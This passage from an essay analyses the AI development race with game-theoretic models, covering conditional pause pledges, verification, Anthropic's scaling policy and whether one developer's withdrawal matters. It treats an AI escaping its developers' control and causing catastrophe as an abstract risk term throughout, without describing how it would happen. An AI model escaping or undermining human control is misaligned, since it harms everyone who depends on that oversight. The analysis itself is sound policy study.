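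The excuse can also be true because a rival can't tell that the speaker has stopped. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, explained that a pause in AI is harder to verify than older kinds of arms control because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and their chips and data have many other uses. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark noted that countries had verified other agreements, such as the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but that building the means of verification and the trust took decades. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if a stop takes long enough to detect, both firms can end up racing until disaster strikes, because the rival's response would come too late to make stopping worthwhile. Faster detection rules this out when both firms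 are known to be rational, although each is still tempted to let the other stop first.

Y may also be insincere. If Y says it would stop but wouldn't, X's excuse is true. X doesn't have to be sure of this to keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop. When the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until the disaster, even if each would have stopped on seeing the other stop. The suspicion gives each firm a reason to race, but it doesn't make the excuse true.

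Finally, a rival might respond sincerely but too late. Suppose that AI systems do most AI research, and that Y needs two months to confirm that X has stopped and to wind down its own work. If the dominance doctrine is right about small leads, Y could gain a permanent lead in that time. "If we stop, they will go on" would then be true during the two months that mattered, even though Y would stop within the year. Favaro and Clark likewise warn that whoever continues during a pause could inherit the lead.

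### Racing because the others race

A reciprocal policy doesn't tell a firm what to do until it knows what the other is doing. If both firms have one, the policies are compatible with two quite different outcomes:

| Firm X | Firm Y | Is each firm following its policy? |
|---|---|---|
| races | races | yes |
| races | stops | no, since X should stop and Y should race |
| stops | races | no, since X should race and Y should stop |
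| stops | stops | yes |

The policies don't favour the last row over the first. The outcome depends on where the firms start and what they expect of each other. If X expects Y to race, X races. Y sees this and races too, and X concludes that it was right about Y. If X had expected Y to stop, and Y had expected the same of X, both would have stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the firms trust each other moderately, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable, with the same firms, profits and risks. When trust is high, rational firms become very unlikely to race forever.

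X has confirmed only its belief that Y will race, and that belief was self-fulfilling. Its belief that Y would go on if X stopped is false, but X never finds that out, because the only sure test is to stop. Even after watching Y build at full speed for years, X couldn't tell whether Y was determined to build or was waiting for X to stop.

The American companies may be roughly in this position. More than 1,200 of their employees signed the July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that the pace may soon require a slowdown but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the signatories, who included chief executives: "It is their company. They could just stop." The consistency argument partly supports his reply, because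 people at rival companies signed the same text and could see one another's names. The support would be stronger if the companies could check one another's work and had no rivals outside the group.

Between countries, attempts to escape the problem can make it worse. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be completely rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward, at least unless there was very strong evidence of danger. He supports export controls on advanced chips, which would keep America ahead. Bauschard answers that a large American lead might make Beijing think it was running out of time to respond, and cites a warning that Chinese leaders could act against Taiwan or American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. If they did, the American belief that China is a dangerous rival would have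 been partly self-fulfilling.

### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments' statements have been closer to excuses than to offers to slow down. When Amodei published his September essay, President Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The same week Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and that all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook for containing China. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, warned of the danger of AI in the hands of hostile forces and accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. Xi Jinping's call for a global framework for governing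 AI is the closest of these Chinese statements to what Hassabis said at Davos. But *The Korea Times*, which reports all of them, doesn't mention any Chinese official offering to slow down if the Americans did.

Amodei's terms may have made such an offer less likely. He wants cooperation with China on pacing but also wants the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A Chinese official could reasonably take this as a proposal that both sides slow down while America stays ahead, rather than an offer to stop if China stops. Scholars at Fudan University also noted that Anthropic's June proposal for a pause came with strict limitations, and that the company thought a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less.

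Before the September dialogue between the US and Chinese governments, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to share their fears about loss of control and to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development. It saw signs that China might be open to this. In November Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could give each country a little more evidence of what the other is doing and what it fears, though it commits neither to stopping.

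### What Anthropic makes conditional

Anthropic has put more of its conditions in writing than the others quoted here. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the original commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment didn't mention competitors. Anthropic dropped it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's explanation that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

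The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relies on the worse-actor version of the argument. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. An appendix lists the commitments that depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

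| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
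| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

No row contains a promise to stop if the others stop. The second comes closest, but it depends on competitors being careful, not on their having paused. It is also a reciprocal policy, with the weakness shown in the previous table. If every company adopted it, they could all be careful, but they could also all be careless without breaking it, because no company's commitment would apply until the others had shown strong safety measures.

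Neither promise to delay covers the most dangerous case, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't commit to doing so. In effect, Anthropic promises to hold back when the counterfactual premise is temporarily false because nobody else is close, and reserves its judgement when the premise might be true. In an online discussion of the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy massive, and said Anthropic employees had never described the original commitment as depending on other companies.

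Favaro and Clark went further in June. They wrote that if there were systems for verifying that developers around the world had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is essentially Firm L's offer, stated as a forecast.

In his September essay, Amodei separated the parts of his plan for "pacing the frontier" that Anthropic would carry out alone from those that needed others to act. Whatever anyone else did, Anthropic would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. To limit the speed of progress, companies in democratic countries would have to reach an agreement, in some cases with government support because of legal obstacles, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding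 with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Giving evaluators access doesn't slow anything by itself, but it addresses the problem that companies can't see whether a competitor has stopped, because evaluators inside every company could confirm that the others had slowed down.

One of Amodei's conditions does not depend on competitors. In his November essay, he claimed that AI can be built safely but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Read literally, this is a promise to stop unilaterally, with Anthropic itself judging whether the condition is met. That is hard to reconcile with the warning in the company's policy that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe, and with his insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Short unilateral delays are clearly possible, though. OpenAI's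 pause in September and Anthropic's six-week delay in November both came after Axios had reported that no company could risk slowing down alone.

### What would a pledge cost?

Activists have tried to turn remarks like those at Davos into promises. On 21 March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race marched on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, expected about 140 people. In a forum post, *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026), he said the marchers wanted each chief executive to state whether he would stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same. Anthropic's retreat from its old commitment had prompted the march. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* that the marchers left out Google DeepMind because Hassabis had already informally agreed to something similar.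 For a second march in July, Trazzi added China to the condition and Google to the targets. He also objected that a company that "expects" to pause has not committed to anything.

Sceptics think such a commitment would be worth little. A company that is sure its rivals will never stop can promise to stop if they do, without expecting to have to keep its word. Alexander called the request reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protests would mainly raise awareness. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, was harsher about Anthropic's June proposal, which he linked to its coming sale of shares. He said the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*.

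The cost of a pledge depends on whether the company making it is sincere. A sincere company loses nothing if the others stop, because it prefers a mutual pause to a race. An insincere company would rather race on alone, so if the others stop, it must either give up the gains from racing or break its promise. Its expected cost is the chance that the others stop, multiplied by the smaller of those two losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that racing on alone would be worth $50 billion and that breaking the promise would cost $10 billion in lawsuits, lost staff and lost customers. If the chance of the others stopping is 1%, the pledge costs the insincere company $100 million, which the good publicity might well cover. If the chance is 20%, the pledge costs it $2 billion, and signing becomes fairly good evidence of sincerity.

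The sceptics are right, then, that a pledge reveals little while its condition looks hopeless. It reveals even less if companies can easily withdraw it, and Anthropic's replacement of its 2023 commitment suggests that they can. But each company that signs raises the chance that the condition is met. The early pledges carry little risk, while the last one would bring the pause into force and so hurt any company that didn't mean its pledge. Katja Grace also doubts that the chance is as low as people suppose. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she points out that four of the people supposedly trapped in the race are Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, and asks what would stop them if they decided together to pause. She accepts that they would also need China's leader, but doesn't see why he couldn't be reached or persuaded.

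A refusal to sign can reveal more than a signature. A company that says it won't sign because the condition will never be met hasn't explained its refusal, since signing would then require nothing of it. It may have other reasons, such as its lawyers' worries about agreements between competitors, or a reluctance to tell investors that it could halt its main product. Or, like Firm F, it may intend to build whatever happens, in which case "if no one else does it, I will" is true of it.

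If every company in the race promises to stop only once all the others *have stopped*, no pause can start, because each waits for the rest. They could pause together if each instead promised to stop on a set date provided all the others *have signed*. The marchers' phrase, "credibly does the same", could mean either kind of promise. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge of the second kind for individual researchers, who would agree to stop working on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their colleagues signed, so nobody would have to go first. A website would verify where the signatories worked and publish running totals for each company, but keep their names secret, including from their employers, until enough had signed for the pledge to take effect.

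## Is racing the best choice whatever the rival does?

A company's promise to stop if the others stop is sincere only if it would rather stop with them than carry on alone. Many defenders of racing doubt that any company or country would prefer to stop. They think the prize for being first is so large that each side should build whether or not its rival does, and that an agreement would last only until someone saw a chance to break it. They are right if catastrophe is unlikely enough, or mild enough compared with the prize. If the danger is great enough, each side does better to hold back when the other does, but it should still build if it expects the other to build.

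### Prisoners and hunters

Game theorists call a choice a dominant strategy if it serves a player best whatever the other player does. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. A suspect gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other than by staying silent, whatever the other does, so betrayal is the dominant strategy. But if both betray each other, both spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent.

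In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who goes after the stag while the other chases rabbits gets nothing. Each hunter therefore does best by doing what they expect the other to do. Both hunting the stag and both chasing rabbits are Nash equilibria, which means that neither hunter could do better by changing course alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both players betray each other.

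In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, a player whose partner defects should defect too. The games differ when the partner cooperates, because the suspect should still betray a silent accomplice, but the hunter should help to catch the stag. "If they build, we should build" is therefore true in both games, so showing only that doesn't show that the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A threshold for the danger

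Analysts often start from the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) applies it to the United States and China and finds that they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would produce the most economic growth. A philosophy teacher objected to this description of the race in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026.

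The post's model has two sides, each of which decides once whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If the side that finishes first keeps control of its AI, it gets W and the other side gets −W, on the assumption that the winner gains what it takes from the loser. The side that finishes first loses control of its AI with probability p, and in that catastrophe each side gets −D. If both build, they are equally likely to finish first. The first superintelligence defeats or prevents any later one, so p is the same whether one side builds or both do.

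If I build alone, I win with probability 1 − p and suffer the catastrophe with probability p, so my average payoff is (1 − p)W − pD. If only the rival builds, I lose instead of winning and the risk of catastrophe is the same, so my average payoff is −(1 − p)W − pD. If we both build, I am equally likely to win or lose, so those payoffs cancel out, leaving −pD.

| | The rival builds | The rival doesn't build |
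|---|---|---|
| I build | −pD | (1 − p)W − pD |
| I don't build | −(1 − p)W − pD | 0 |

The first column shows that if the rival builds, I do better by building too, by a margin of (1 − p)W. This margin is positive unless catastrophe is certain, so "if they build, I should build" holds at any lower risk.

Now suppose the rival doesn't build. I do better by building only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD. Adding pW to both sides turns this into W > p(W + D), so the condition is

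p < W/(W + D).

Below this threshold, building is the best choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above it, the game is a Stag Hunt, and building is the best choice only if the rival also builds.

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is W/(W + 9W), or 10%. The next table uses W = 10 and D = 90 to compare a risk below the threshold with one above it.

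| Outcome | My payoff if p is 5% | My payoff if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Only I build | 5 | −10 |
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At either risk, a side does better by joining the race than by watching its rival win it (−4.5 against −14 at the lower risk, and −18 against −26 at the higher risk of 20%). But building alone gains 5 at the lower risk and loses 10 at the higher one. So at a risk of 20%, a side that knew its rival had stopped would stop too, even without a treaty.

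The result depends a lot on how people compare catastrophe with victory. The post's author considers it conservative to treat catastrophe as nine times as bad as winning is good, because catastrophe means losing control of the future and probably extinction. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. One reader replied that the prize could be as large as the loss or larger, since building superintelligence quickly might allow an ageing leader to live almost forever instead of dying. If winning were twice as good as catastrophe is bad, the threshold would be 67%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, which is at or above the threshold on the author's nine-to-one ratio. But nobody can tell which game they think they are playing without knowing how much they value winning.

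In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found a similar threshold from different assumptions. In their model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each country only chooses whether to speed up at the expense of safety. Both countries benefit from AGI, but the first benefits more. If either speeds up, the added danger harms both equally. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of being first, and its expected gain is that increase multiplied by the advantage of being first over being second. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if this gain is greater than the harm to each country. For example, if speeding up raises a country's chance from 50% to 75% and being first is worth 60 more than being second, the expected gain is 15. If the harm is 10, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the harm is 20, it is a coordination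 game like the Stag Hunt, in which neither country gains by speeding up if the other goes slowly.

### How sure must each side be?

Above the threshold, a pause can last without enforcement, but each side still has to believe that the other will keep to it. The model also shows how strong this belief must be. Let q be the probability that the rival pauses. If it does pause, I do better by pausing, and the difference is pD − (1 − p)W. If it builds, I do better by building, and the difference is (1 − p)W. Weighting the two differences by q and 1 − q shows that pausing is the better bet when

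q > (1 − p)W/(pD).

With W at 10 and D at 90, a side that puts the risk at 12% should pause only if it is about 81% sure that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 44% at a risk of 20% and to 11% at a risk of 50%, so each side needs less trust in the other as the technology gets more dangerous.

The post points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. The threshold comes from comparing building alone with a mutual pause, and I lose the race in neither case. So a greater fear of the rival's victory can't turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does make trust harder. If the loss were 50 instead of 10, the threshold would stay at 10%, but at a risk of 20% I would have to be 71% sure that the rival would pause, instead of 44%.

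### The secret breakout

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case that no agreement could hold. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage and that the survival of the free world is at stake. He called hopes for a safety treaty fanciful. He argued that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each side would be tempted to break the treaty and rush to superintelligence, and would fear that the other was about to do so. He asked how well climate treaties had worked, and thought AI was a much harder problem.

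*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length a 2026 argument by Hunter Ash, who also contrasted superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and others hesitate to attack it because it can fire back. Ash argued that for people who fear superintelligence, building it is the same as using it. A country that kept its promise not to build it would have no way to retaliate if a rival built it in secret and kept control of it. He concluded that mutual deterrence could work only if the probability of doom were "well north of 50%".

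In the model, this figure is the threshold for someone who thinks catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. Ash's main worry is that the side that kept its promise would be helpless. That is a worry about losing, so it doesn't affect the threshold. The post's author also questions the contrast with nuclear weapons. If each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but a first strike would weaken the retaliation, then each prefers peace if the other keeps the peace, and prefers to strike first if war is coming. Those preferences also make a Stag Hunt, although each side holds back because it fears the enemy's missiles, whereas in an AI race it would hold back because it fears its own AI.

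In Aschenbrenner's argument, a country might break a treaty because it is tempted to race while its rival complies, or because it fears that its rival will break the treaty. The temptation exists only below the threshold, but the fear can start a race on either side of it. Secrecy makes the fear more reasonable, because if a country could hide a large project, its rival would have little basis for being 44% or 71% sure that the treaty was holding. So even if the race is a Stag Hunt, Aschenbrenner could still be right that a treaty would fail for lack of inspection.

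The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls such a failure a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. This corresponds to the bad equilibrium of a Stag Hunt, where each country is responding sensibly to the other but both would be better off if they stopped together.

Two sides can find it easier to keep an agreement when they face the same choice repeatedly. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. A country that speeds up can then expect its rival to speed up permanently in response. This threat can keep both from speeding up, even where a single decision would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, provided AGI is probably many rounds away and slower development is better for them in the meantime. As AGI gets closer,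 fewer rounds remain in which to punish a country that speeds up, so the threat becomes weaker just when Aschenbrenner expects the breakout.

He also thought the danger was a reason to be ahead, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate a treaty from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this assumes a great deal. China would have to let America reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. America would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences, and would have to care enough about safety to use its lead for it.

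### Does racing change the odds?

The LessWrong model treats p as fixed, as if two companies racing each other would be as careful as one working alone. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early mathematical model of an AI race in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. The probability of disaster in their model varies with the teams' abilities, their hostility to one another and what they know. According to Abraham and colleagues, the model leaves out teams' reasons for investing in the race. Each team also chooses only once, so none can respond if a rival slows down.

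If racing makes everyone less careful, even the claim "if they build, I should build" can fail. Take W as 10 and D as 90 again, and suppose a rival working alone would have a 20% chance of losing control. If I stay out, my payoff is −26. If I join and the risk stays at 20%, my payoff is −18, so I should join. But if the competition raises the risk to 30%, my payoff from joining is −27, and I should stay out even though the rival is building. With these figures, holding back is the dominant strategy once competition raises the risk above about 29%.

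The post reaches a similar result by assuming that the loser's AI could also escape control and cause a catastrophe. A second project would then add a second source of danger, so at high levels of risk each side would prefer to stay out whatever the other did.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing adds to the danger. They start with a Prisoner's Dilemma that represents the pro-racing view, then revise its payoffs in two steps.

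| Outcome | Starting payoff | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only I race | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision rests on several separate dangers: people could lose control of AI, its owners could misuse it, a country could start a war to stop a rival from getting it, and rapid change could overwhelm institutions or gradually shift power from people to machines. Technical work on alignment addresses only the loss of control. Addressing the other dangers requires laws, agreements and habits, which a race would leave no time to develop.

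They add that much safety research is useful only to developers who can stop. A test showing that a model is dangerous does little good if the company has to release it anyway. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers also have half as long to study each model before the next one replaces it.

The second revision is that the prize for winning may be smaller. To dominate its rivals, a country may need an AI fifteen steps ahead of theirs, not just one. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because rivals could steal the model or sabotage the data centres. Recursive self-improvement could produce a large lead, but would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control. In terms of the LessWrong model, the first revision raises p and the second lowers W. If a winner had only an even chance of turning its lead into dominance, so that W fell from 10 to 5, the threshold would fall from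 10% to about 5%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but their revised table supports this only narrowly. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back both give 3. If the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0, so racing still never does worse. They warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, and they take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. Their main reply is that no rival is certain to race, and that a side that races persuades the other that it must race too. Suppose the rival would definitely race if I did. Then racing gives me 1, and holding back gives me 3 times the chance that the rival holds back too. Holding back is better if that chance is more than one in three.

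Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that W and p tend to rise together. The pioneers of electricity, cars and computers got rich, but their countries didn't end up ruling the world, and every developed country now has all three. He thinks being slightly behind in AI would matter enormously only if AI suddenly began to improve itself very fast, which is also when developers would have the least time to correct it. People who dismiss the danger because AI is an ordinary technology therefore have no reason to fear losing the race, and people who do fear losing it should worry about alignment. This is a good reply to anyone who combines a high W with a p near zero without explaining why, but it isn't conclusive, because believers in the dominance doctrine expect explosive progress and still think the winner can stay in control.

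### People racing and incentives to race

Katja Grace distinguishes between people racing and incentives that make racing wise. Two companies building as fast as they can may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each would go on even if the other stopped. They may be in a Stag Hunt, where each would stop if it expected the other to stop, but expects it to continue. Or they may have misjudged the danger and be in a game where each should stop whatever the other does. All three cases look like a race from outside. The companies' speed shows what their leaders believe or stand to gain, so outsiders have to examine the payoffs separately to tell whether racing is wise.

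Grace's 2023 TIME essay, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, gives the main reason to think that the payoffs differ from those of an ordinary arms race. In theory, one side in an arms race can always pull ahead and win, but in a race to build AI, the winner may be the AI. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by walking carefully. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob.

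Whether he should sprint depends on more than the fact that he is in a race. Grace lists five other factors: how much safety people gain by going slowly, how far one party's precautions protect the others, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger grows when more people speed up, and how others will respond. On thin ice, each additional runner adds to the strain, so p rises.

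She also asks whose payoffs count. Researchers and investors may care a lot whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it hardly matters to most people. Someone with no stake in the prize has a W close to zero, and so a threshold close to zero, but shares in D like everyone else. For an executive who expects fame and fortune from winning, the same race with the same risk can be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Company leaders who say "we have to race" on the public's behalf may therefore be right only about themselves.

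### Firms that can watch each other

The two identical firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reconsider at every moment until they stop, whereas each side in the LessWrong model decides only once. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of disaster at any moment depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology advances. Using existing technology adds no danger in this model.

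A firm decides whether to continue development by weighing the expected gain in future profits against the risk of losing them all. If another month would raise all its future profits by 3% and carries a 2% risk of ending them, the firm continues. Once the monthly risk exceeds 3%, it is better to stop.

When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, development has a lower and an upper limit. Neither firm can expect development to end before the point where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never started, would stop. The upper limit is the point mentioned earlier, where going further wouldn't be worth the risk even if the rival stood still. It can lie beyond the lower limit because a firm that pulls ahead of an equal takes business from it. Between these limits, the firms may stop at different times, or they may stop together at the upper one. With the figures behind one of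 Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the lower limit works out at about 1.9 units of development and the upper limit at about 3.5, where the rate of disaster is nearly twice that at the lower limit.

In this example, a firm with no rivals would still have gone as far as the lower limit of 1.9, and accepted the danger, for its own profit. Competition could explain only the distance from 1.9 to 3.5, so it would not excuse all of the risk a company takes.

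In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the technology is already so dangerous that both firms should stop immediately, but each may be slow to detect that the other has stopped. If a firm's current profit per period is 1, a future in which both stop is worth 10 to it, and racing until disaster is worth about 1.2. Stopping while the rival never notices is worth about 0.7, because the firm loses business and the danger continues. Stopping therefore risks a small loss for a large gain, so it is worthwhile even if the rival has only a modest chance of noticing in time. Racing for ever is self-enforcing only if news that a firm has stopped takes, on average, more than 15 times as long to reach its rival as disaster takes to arrive.

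Impatient firms need much faster news. If the firms discounted future profits at five times the rate, the limit would fall from 15 times to three times. When news is fast enough, the firms stop only a little beyond the upper limit, and the extra distance shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

The same example also shows how much suspicion a pause can survive, if a firm that will never stop counts as irrational. If news takes on average twice as long to arrive as disaster, the formulas give three regions of trust:

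| How likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than about 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, or may race until disaster |
| More than about 17% | Rational firms can still stop at once, and the chance that two of them race for ever falls quickly as trust grows |

If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. In the middle region, a firm is willing to stop at the same moment as its rival, but not earlier. In the top region, stopping first can also be worthwhile.

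Better monitoring doesn't always help. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will respond sooner. But a firm also loses less by continuing until the rival has demonstrably stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops. When trust is about 8% in this example, rational firms can stop together if news is slow. If news speeds up somewhat, they race until disaster. Stopping together becomes possible again only when the average delay in news drops to roughly half the expected time until disaster, because it is then rational for one firm to stop first.

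The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for OpenAI or Anthropic. They are low because the example assumes a safe future is worth about eight times as much as a race. A company that expected to earn little from its existing models, or to lose its investors if it stopped, would need more trust that its rival would stop too.

### When rivals disagree about the danger

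In the cases discussed so far, both sides agree about the risk. They also agree in Abraham and colleagues' model, which gives both countries the same information. Real developers disagree widely about it, and a single optimist can be enough to prevent a pause.

Suppose W is still 10 and D is still 90, but I put the risk at 20% while my rival puts it at 5%. By my estimate we are in a Stag Hunt, and I would gladly stop if my rival did. By my rival's estimate we are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it should build no matter what I do. If I know this, I should build as well, since I expect −18 from racing and −26 from staying out. The only equilibrium is a race that I consider disastrous. My excuse that "if we stop, they will go on" is then true because my rival thinks I am exaggerating the risk.

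More competitors make this more likely. Suppose that each company has an independent 80% chance of judging the risk to be above its threshold. The chance that all of them do so is 64% with two companies, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Rendall and colleagues connect this problem with the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome for all. That actor is also likely to be mistaken, because if honest estimates scatter around the true risk, the lowest is probably too low.

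Even two pessimists can end up racing if each takes the other for an optimist. If the risk is 20%, pausing makes sense for each only if it is at least 44% sure that the other will pause too. A company that has never heard its rival admit the danger may not be that sure. This is why Abraham and colleagues want mechanisms that give both countries common knowledge of the risks, so that each side knows the danger and knows that the other knows it. A competitor's warning does little to create this knowledge, because a company that merely wanted its rivals to slow down would issue the same warning.

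A treaty with penalties is still possible even if the disagreement is real. The optimist in the example also prefers a mutual pause, which gives it 0, to a race, which gives it −4.5. But it would gain 5 by breaking the agreement. A penalty worth more than 5 would remove that temptation and turn its Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. An optimist who also thought that losing would do little harm would be harder to persuade. If losing did it no harm, it would expect to gain 0.25 from the race and would have no interest in a mutual pause.

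Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same distinction between verification, which lets each side know what the other is doing, and enforcement, which changes what each side gains by cheating. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but say few people have made concrete proposals. They think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations. It would also have to work before any country built superintelligence, because if Aschenbrenner is right about the prize, a country that had built it and kept control of it would no longer need to fear sanctions.

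## How much does it matter if one developer withdraws?

Until governments agree on a treaty with penalties that strong, a developer that fears its own technology can only decide for itself whether to leave the race. Leaving is sure to change nothing only if "someone else will do it" means that a replacement is certain to step in, would do all the abandoned work without delay, and would cause exactly as much harm. Each of these is a matter of degree. In the oil market, for example, economists estimate that other producers make up a little over half of what one producer withholds.

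### The replacement threshold

Let H be the expected harm if I act, H2 the expected harm if a replacement acts instead, and r the probability that a replacement acts if I withdraw. After I withdraw, the expected harm is r times H2. So withdrawing reduces expected harm whenever

H > r × H2.

Suppose that a developer would do 10 units of harm (H = 10) and its replacement would do 12 (H2 = 12). Withdrawing lowers the expected harm if r, the probability of replacement, is below 10/12, or about 0.83. If r is 0.7, the expected harm falls from 10 to 8.4. If r is 0.9, it rises to 10.8. So the fact that a developer's rivals would do more harm doesn't by itself justify staying.

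| Harm from the replacement, compared with mine | Withdrawing increases expected harm if r is above |
|---|---|
| The same | no value of r |
| 1.2 times as much | 83% |
| Twice as much | 50% |
| Five times as much | 20% |

Developers can easily overstate both r and H2. Even if somebody is almost certain to build the technology, r may be much lower. And H2 should be the average harm across everyone who might step in, weighted by how likely each is to do so, not the harm the worst of them would do. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the replacement is a careful rival that would do harm of 8, and a 30% chance that it is a reckless one that would do harm of 20. The average is 11.6, which puts the threshold at 86%. A developer that compared itself only with the reckless rival would put it at 50%. If Anthropic closed, for instance, its customers and staff might go mainly to OpenAI and Google, and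 a Chinese laboratory's conduct would count toward H2 only in proportion to the share of Anthropic's work it took over.

The replacement may also do only a share c of the work. If the harm is proportional to the work, the condition becomes H > r × c × H2. With r at 0.9 and c at 0.8, the expected harm after withdrawal is 8.64, so withdrawing is better again.

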